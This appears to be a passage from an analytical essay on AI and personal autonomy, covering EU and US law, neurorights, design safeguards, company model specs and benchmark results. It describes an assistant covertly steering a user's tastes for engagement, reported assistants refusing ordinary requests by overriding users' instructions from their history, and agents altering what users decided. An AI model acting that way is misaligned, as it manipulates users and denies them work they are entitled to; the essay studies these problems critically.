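The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions (Article 25). The ban doesn't require proof of significant harm, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's consumer law on unfair practices.

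Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The man with the cooking videos could use this option to see an unprofiled feed. That would give him something to compare his new tastes with, which several accounts of autonomy seem to require.

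An option like this does little for users if the app keeps resetting it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, because the apps kept returning them to the profiled one. The campaign group Bits of Freedom brought the case, and Meta appealed. Uber's driver app had the same fault when it restored its queue of rides after each break.

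In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X for three breaches. One was selling blue checkmarks that made accounts look verified when X hadn't meaningfully checked who was behind them. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised feed were addictive and broke the DSA. The TikTok case is closer to preference shaping, but it concerns compulsive use rather than what people come to like.

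American federal law relies on a more general rule that lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. A practice is "unfair" only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. Texas has had a law specifically on AI manipulation since January 2026, but it covers only systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

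### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital services. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

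Article 10 of the proposal would extend the DSA's ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business with an online interface. Ten "dark patterns", interface tricks that push people into choices, would be illegal in all circumstances. They include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

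Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily visits, as well as some interactions with AI. A leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong conversations, according to 东方财富网's newswire report *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that Article 17 and a separate proposal on children's safety are the first to include "addictive design" in the operative provisions of EU legislation.

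Companies would only have to provide an off switch for most of these features. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, compares the result to cookie banners, which companies made so cumbersome that people blamed the law. She adds that 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Those respondents chose to answer a consultation, so they may not be typical. But her objection doesn't depend on the figure, because people who have trouble stopping are probably among the least likely to look for a switch.

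Others worry that new rules would go too far. Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already covers these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. CERRE, a think tank on regulation, cautions in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) that careless rules could remove the benefits of potentially addictive features. For example, a daily streak can keep someone learning Spanish, and she may be glad of the pressure. By contrast, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, waiting for companies to restrain themselves is unlikely to work.

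The proposal's rules on personal weaknesses are fairly narrow. It would ban adverts based on profiling if the advertiser knows with reasonable certainty that the viewer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data. This would probably stop the skin-cream advert aimed at a fourteen-year-old. The Commission's preferred option had also included a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the relevant article. A company that targeted a thirty-year-old at her lowest moment could still breach the general rules, because the proposal accepts that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as age or disability (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

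The proposal also sets rules for AI agents that make contracts for consumers, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. When people first use such an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only certain kinds, such as those above a set price, or let the agent act alone. They could change this setting at any time. The rules would apply even if the user approves each purchase, so they would probably cover OpenAI's dots. A duty to disclose information is meant to keep agents from becoming "double agents" that serve someone else.

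These rules resemble Floridi and Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" model and share its weakness, which is that someone who picks full automation on the first day may never open the settings again.

### An assistant that changes someone's tastes

The gaps between these laws are easiest to see in a case with no lie and no obvious victim. Suppose a woman in Lyon who loves long novels talks to an AI assistant every evening about what to read. The company trained the assistant to keep people coming back, and because readers of serial thrillers come back more often, the assistant mentions thrillers a little more each week. Everything it tells her about the books is true. A year later she reads only thrillers. She enjoys them, and she spends no more time or money than before.

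| Rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, because nobody made a significant decision about her |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, because there is no significant harm, and perhaps no manipulative technique |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No, because the assistant exploits no listed vulnerability and does no significant harm |
| DSA, Article 25 | Probably not, because a private conversation with an assistant is not normally an online platform |
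| DSA, Article 38 | Only if the suggestions come from a recommender on a very large platform or search engine |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Possibly, if the steering counts as manipulation or materially distorts her economic behaviour |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Only if the assistant has features that encourage compulsive or excessive use |

No rule in force clearly prohibits what the assistant did. Apart from Article 22, the GDPR lets her ask what data the company holds about her and, depending on its legal grounds for using the data, object to the profiling or withdraw her consent. But she would first have to suspect that something had happened. Existing consumer law could apply to the company if it misled her or distorted her decisions as a consumer, but a regulator would have the same trouble proving it as under the new proposal.

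Article 10 of the proposed Act is the best candidate. Sibony and colleagues point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so a company could break the rules without selling her anything. A regulator could argue that the assistant distorted her decision to come back each evening. The company would reply that she came back because she liked the thrillers, and that an assistant is supposed to recommend books people will like.

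Both could be right. The assistant may have changed what she considers a good visit without manipulating her into any single one. Christman would ask how she would feel about her new taste if she learned where it came from, but none of these rules depends on her answer. They were written for wrongs that happen at a particular moment of choice, and the wrong done to her was spread over a year.

### New rights over the mind

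Some lawyers and ethicists would fill this gap with rights that don't depend on harm. The law already gives people such a right over their bodies, so a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. In 2014 the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued that the law protects minds much less well than bodies, and proposed a right to mental self-determination.

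The best-known list of new rights is the four that Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed in 2017 in response to technology that reads or alters the brain. *Cognitive liberty* is the freedom to decide whether to use such technology. *Mental privacy* protects information about the mind, and *mental integrity* protects the mind from harmful interference. *Psychological continuity* protects people's sense of who they are from unwanted alteration, even if this does no other harm. The legal scholar Nita Farahany uses "cognitive liberty" more broadly to mean self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences.

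Parts of these rights already exist. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental as well as physical integrity, and human rights treaties protect freedom of thought. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete brain data that the company's headset had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. Because the case concerned brain data, it offers little guidance on whether a chatbot may change someone's taste in books.

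An obvious objection is vagueness, since a fine or an injunction needs a definite act and "interference with the mind" could describe almost anything a person sees or hears. Susser and colleagues raise a similar problem with broad concepts such as "surveillance capitalism", which they consider "too big to wield surgically". Psychological continuity is a little clearer because it concerns a person's identity, but the reader in Lyon probably can't use it, since few people would say she became someone else by giving up long novels.

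A right that protected her might also cover ordinary persuasion, since a friend who kept lending her thrillers could have had the same effect. Bublitz and Merkel try to avoid this by distinguishing direct interventions, such as drugs or brain stimulation, from indirect ones, which people take in through their senses and can think about. The law would be much stricter about direct interventions. This would protect friends, novelists and political campaigners, but the law would also be more lenient towards the assistant, because it only talked to her.

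Susser and colleagues' test of whether an influence is hidden would better distinguish the assistant from the friend. She knows roughly why her friend lends her books, but not that the assistant favours thrillers because their readers come back. If people can weigh an influence once they know about it, the law could simply require the company to tell her. But warnings did not stop biased writing assistants from shifting people's attitudes, so a warning might not stop the assistant from changing her tastes, and it might give the company a defence.

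Consent also complicates any of these rights. If people can waive a right to mental integrity, companies will ask them to waive it on the first screen, when they ask for consent to cookies. If people can't waive it, the reader couldn't ask an assistant to wean her off thrillers, and someone afraid of flying couldn't use one to overcome the fear. A rule could accept consent only when a person names the change she wants and can stop it at any time. This would allow both uses and exclude the company's undisclosed preference for thrillers, but a regulator would still have to show that the preference existed.

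## Building AI systems that respect autonomy

No law in force clearly protects the reader in Lyon whose assistant led her from long novels to thrillers, but its maker could have designed it to ask her now and then what she wanted to read more of, or to tell her that it favoured thrillers. Companies can make changes like these without proof of harm, but they have to be willing to, and they need some evidence that the changes work. For most such proposals, there is little evidence.

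### Giving the machine a different job

Decision-support software often drafts a report or suggests a diagnosis and leaves a person to catch its mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues blame this arrangement for much of the harm to competence, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors and get little practice at the work itself. In self-driving cars, for example, drivers who trust the automation more take longer to react. This delay doesn't appear when the person does the driving and the car only nudges the wheel and changes the pressure in the pedal.

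In breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally examine each patient's scans. In Sweden, Dembrower and colleagues replaced one of them with an AI system and sent a patient for further tests if either the radiologist or the AI flagged a possible cancer. Screening became more sensitive and much more efficient. The radiologist worked independently of the AI, so she got the same practice from each scan as before. The study measured cancers found, not autonomy, but its design avoids the usual route to deskilling.

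Some tasks can't be split this way. For example, a coding assistant has to work on the same code as the programmer. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people in such jobs should regularly do the task without AI, much as pilots keep up their skills through required training. They know of no results on whether this works for people who use AI.

Employers and regulators can also undo a good design by punishing people who disagree with the machine. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences. Training doesn't help a doctor who can't safely disagree. Even a doctor who can disagree protects her patient only if she uses that freedom. These designs therefore do more for the people who use a machine's advice than for the people it affects.

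### Signals that advice may be wrong

Explanations do not always help people judge a machine's advice. When researchers evaluated popular explanation techniques, users became no better at rejecting wrong advice or accepting right advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

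Buijsman and colleagues would rather give people *defeaters*, pieces of information that count against relying on the system's advice. A defeater can cast doubt on the system, for instance by warning a radiologist that a scan is unlike those in the training data. It can also support another conclusion. If a NarxCare warning came with a note that a vet wrote the prescription, the doctor would know that the painkillers behind the warning were for a dog.

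Software can already detect unusual inputs, but Buijsman and colleagues accept that there is still a lack of evidence that warning users about them helps. The benefit would depend heavily on how often the warnings appeared, since doctors who see too many alerts begin to ignore them. Warnings about unusual scans also would not catch mistakes on scans that look ordinary.

### Making people think first

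A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts someone who is about to accept an answer and makes them reason about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. An AI system might hide its recommendation until the user has committed to her own answer.

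In the experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such prompts reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations did. They most helped people who enjoy demanding thought, who probably need them least. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work suggesting that prompts can make automation bias worse.

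All this concerns wrong answers to particular questions, but Buijsman and colleagues hope that friction could also protect people's values, by making them notice an influence they would otherwise absorb. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of people writing with a slanted assistant detected the slant when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't. But warnings did not stop such assistants from shifting people's views, so noticing may not be enough. According to *AI Watchdog*, nobody seems to have tested forcing prompts against manipulation in a long conversation with a chatbot.

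The prompts that work best also tend to frustrate users most, and people will turn off a feature that irritates them or switch to a product without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends saving friction for critical decision points. For example, an agent could interrupt its user before emailing her landlord but not before buying coffee.

An assistant could also respond to signs of inattention. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people using a chatbot that researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much often didn't read the task properly and pasted in whole paragraphs. An assistant that asked a question only at such moments would annoy fewer people, but it would have to watch users more closely.

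### Permissions a user can take back

The main safeguard for AI agents is the user's control over what an agent may do. A permission can have a spending limit, a list of allowed actions and an expiry date, after which the agent loses its authority unless the user renews the permission. Expiry would help people who allow an agent to act alone when they first set it up and never reopen the settings.

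Withdrawing a permission doesn't change what the agent has inferred about its user. *When History Overrides Intent* collects public reports of assistants that used people's history to override their current instructions. One user asked for another image and called it the last attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, concluded the user was procrastinating and refused. An engineering student said an assistant refused to help choose electrical components while he was logged in, but helped in detail when he signed out. These anecdotes are unverified, and nobody knows how much the history mattered in the student's case. Still, they suggest that people need to be able to inspect and correct an assistant's memory as well as its permissions, and some researchers have built interfaces for this.

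The same paper distinguishes completing a task from *faithful enactment*, carrying out what the user decided. An agent could check for this before asking for approval by showing "cancel" from the user's instruction beside "suspend" in its draft. In the investment experiment, assistants that objected openly made people less likely to send any letter, but the letters they did send carried out their instruction. That is a real drawback, but a person who meets an open objection at least knows there is something to overrule. If she had told the assistant to hold her to a rule, as Alice did with her diet, the case would be different because she would have agreed to the resistance.

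People can be more willing to delegate decisions when they keep some control. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants learned that a human's advice and an algorithm's were equally accurate, and they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised that share by 7 percentage points but made their decisions less accurate. Someone may reasonably accept a slightly worse result to make the final decision themselves. Still, a company could add an adjustment button mainly because it makes automation easier to sell.

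### Feeds that follow considered preferences

None of these controls would have helped the man with the cooking videos, because he picked every clip himself. His feed learned from the clips he watched to the end, though it could have learned from the preferences he wanted to have.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built both kinds of recommender. They first had 898 people rate news articles by how much they *actually* wanted to read each one and how much they would *ideally* want to. They used these ratings to train models to predict either preference from a person's reactions to other articles. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and each got one recommended article, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. The table compares the first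 two groups, counting only the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions led to different articles. All figures except the choice to read are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
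| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal recommender was more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed its recommendations less but valued them more. However, each person saw only one recommendation and had to read the article whether or not they had chosen it, so the trial can't show whether anyone would keep using such a feed for a year.

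Companies might hesitate because the share of people who chose to read fell by 23%, from 52% to 40%, even though the amount people said they would pay for the service rose by 19%. A company funded by subscriptions might like that tradeoff, but one that sells advertising probably wouldn't, and stated willingness to pay is a poor substitute for revenue. Khambatta and colleagues expect resistance for this reason, and suggest that policymakers encourage platforms to disclose what their algorithms optimise and let users adjust it.

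Designers also need a way to find out what someone would ideally want. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that people often can't explain their own preferences. They can rate an article without explaining anything, but their ratings may reflect the kind of reader they want to be seen as. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) suggests showing people a summary of what the system recommended over the past month and how they used it, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well the recommendations and their use matched their goals.

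*Compass* (2026) tested a feed that users steer by writing down what they want. These users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than other users did, but neither difference was statistically significant. Many wrote their preferences in reaction to what the feed had just shown them, such as the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle*, so the feed partly shaped the preferences that were supposed to direct it.

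A well-intentioned intervention can go wrong when a recommender learns from how users respond to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform's campaign to promote social good made the platform more engaging, because the algorithm learned from the behaviour the campaign provoked. The effect outlasted the campaign.

A feed that followed the viewer's ideals would have kept showing him cooking lessons in the first week. If the company introduced it now, it would show him quarrels, because he is wholeheartedly glad to like them. A person's ideal preferences show what he endorses, which is Frankfurt's question, but not how he came to endorse it, which is Christman's. A monthly summary might help with Christman's question if it showed the viewer how his watching had changed and what the software had been rewarded for.

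### Personalisation as help and as leverage

A system needs a good deal of information about someone to serve her considered preferences. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on everybody's average preference suits nobody particularly well. She cites results in which personalised models did 15–30% better than others on the LaMP benchmark. She also sees personalisation as a matter of autonomy, because it avoids imposing the majority's values on people with unusual ones.

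The same information is useful for manipulation. An assistant that has learned that the woman who wants to open a café cares most about independence can look for a lease that leaves her in charge, but it can also sell her a bad franchise by telling her it will make her independent. Jones and Bergen add that a chatbot can ask for information it lacks, and hold back an argument until it has learned enough to present it effectively. Deleting the information would remove this danger, but the assistant would also lose what it needs to help her.

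The size of the danger is unclear. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political conversations, personal details added less than a point to the persuasive effect. In Meta's study, however, a user profile noticeably increased chatbots' inappropriate agreement.

Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalization*, in which a system adapts to individuals but keeps the same safety rules for everyone. A designer could also limit how long a system keeps an inference about a user. Xu and colleagues want systems to respond to a vulnerable situation and drop the assessment when the situation ends. A man whose wife died in March might get more careful replies that spring without still being labelled "vulnerable" the next year. Xu and colleagues warn that permanent labels stigmatise people and give others an excuse to override their decisions.

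### Assistants that ask questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that without AI, the complexity of people's decisions may overwhelm them, but with it, whoever controls the software can nudge them on an enormous scale. He proposes a different kind of assistant, modeled on Socratic dialogue, that would help people examine their own views instead of steering them to a conclusion. It might ask the woman how long she could live without a salary and what she hopes independence would give her, but it wouldn't praise her café plan or advise against it.

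*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support people's agency, provides the closest evidence on whether models can do this. In one test, a simulated student asks for guidance on a problem but doesn't want to be told the answer. In a good reply to a statistics question, the model suggested a small experiment and asked what the student noticed. More typically, models explained every step and gave the answer anyway. The average score across 25 models was 33.5%, and the best was 62%.

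Even a model that only asks questions has to choose which ones to ask. Rahman and colleagues instructed their chatbots not to recommend anything, yet the chatbots still briefly shifted people's priorities towards ambition. "What would success look like?" and "Who would miss you?" are both fair questions about a job in another city, but the first draws attention to achievement and the second to relationships. Questioning seems to reduce steering without eliminating it. It also takes time, which few people will want to spend on a small purchase such as a kettle.

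### Limiting how far a system may change someone

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI will influence what people want and tries to limit the influence. It builds on the model by Carroll and colleagues in which a system's actions can change the person who judges them. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: it may not cause too much conflict between layers of preference, such as a wish to earn more and the family the money is meant for.
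- *Reflective endorsement*: the person, looking back at the end, should not reject what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences may not move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not be expected to grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

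Bounded influence is the most distinctive of these. Let θ_t stand for the person's preferences at time t, π for the system's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy. The system's influence at time t is the distance between the preferences expected under each:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

This gap may never exceed a maximum, δ_max, and the gaps added up over the whole period may not exceed a budget, B.

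Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed moves a viewer's taste for quarrels one point further from the baseline every month, on a scale of 100. The monthly gaps add up to 45 after nine months and 55 after ten, so a budget of 50 for their sum would stop the feed in the tenth month. The paper describes δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. With δ_max set at 10, the feed could move the viewer ten points in the first month and hold him there without breaking either rule until the sixth month, when the sum would exceed 50. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one month to the next.

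The constraints work better together than separately. Bob, whose feed turned him into a conspiracy theorist, might endorse the change afterwards, but epistemic integrity would count against videos that gave him false beliefs. The reader in Lyon is a harder case. Her assistant told her nothing false and she is happy with her thrillers, so any objection would rest mainly on bounded influence, and the result would depend on the baseline. Her taste has changed a great deal from what it would have been without an assistant, but it may be nearly the same as if she had a friend who loves thrillers.

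*Constructive Alignment* does not settle the baseline, the budgets or how to measure preferences. It also acknowledges that a baseline without intervention is wrong for someone already heading into addiction. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that nobody has yet turned into a working system, and current studies cannot come close to measuring how someone's tastes would have developed without a feed.

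### What AI companies promise

The companies that make the most widely used models have written their own rules for how those models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". The October 2025 version also tells models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage emotional reliance on the assistant.

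Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. The document also treats an influence that Claude could not comfortably disclose as a sign that something has gone wrong. Its test for dependence is much like Frankfurt's, and its test for manipulation is much like Susser and colleagues', so it shares the weaknesses of both. For example, the first test would permit a user's dependence if she had come to love it.

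Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which since September 2025 have included "harmful manipulation". According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Those contexts might include an election campaign, but probably not a slow change in what someone reads. The definition also doesn't include dependence.

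In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory. It described experiments in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, randomly assign participants to an AI model or a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. The researchers record both how often the model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

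### What models do in tests

A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". *HumanAgencyBench* gives some idea of how far assistants fell short in 2025. For each of six behaviours, Sturgeon and colleagues sent every model 500 simulated requests, and another model scored the replies, deducting points for specified faults.

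| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual value the user states | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Declines to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
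| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored only 12–24%, so a company's models can lose a good behaviour between versions. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's assistants behave.

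Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst on avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%. The test's design makes this result less alarming than it sounds. The simulated users held odd values, such as a love of palindromes, and had to choose between these and something conventional, such as money. A model lost points for steering them towards the money. Some of that steering may have been unwelcome pressure, but reminding people what they would give up can also be ordinary rational persuasion. The tests also covered only single replies, so they couldn't detect a change in values over months.

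Another complaint is that the test on important decisions marks a model down for deciding whether a user should quit her job even when she has asked it to, which Prunkl might regard as voluntary delegation. Ordinary people also disagree about such cases. When 468 people marked a sample of replies, their agreement with one another was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The marking model agreed more closely with their average marks, at 0.58.

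A company could train its models to score well on such tests, but Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as targets. Research by Anthropic, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, supports this advice. Training on scenarios like those in a test reduced bad behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour seems to carry over better.

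OpenAI had similarly disappointing results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes giving a model extra training on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Which kind the model had seen made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An assistant that declines to choose a user's career in a test might therefore still make that choice for a real user, through small suggestions over a year of conversation.

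### Designers shape people too

A designer has to decide which moments call for friction, which preferences count as considered and how much influence is too much. Critics can fairly object that making these decisions for millions of people is what the designs were supposed to prevent. *Constructive Alignment* largely accepts this objection. It calls its constraints normative choices and claims only to make them explicit so that people can debate them.

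Openness does make a difference. The company in Lyon steered its reader towards thrillers for its own benefit and didn't tell her. A company that sends a monthly summary by default also influences her, but she can see what it is doing, ignore it or turn it off. By Susser and colleagues' standard, only the secret steering could count as manipulation.

Designers can also let users choose how a system infers their preferences. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) proposes this, though it concedes that it is hard to say what should replace engagement as a measure of what people want. The man with the cooking videos could pick a feed that learns from his clicks, his ratings or his stated goals. Most people would probably keep the default, so the company's choice of default would still matter a great deal. But he could change the setting if he noticed that he no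 longer cooked.
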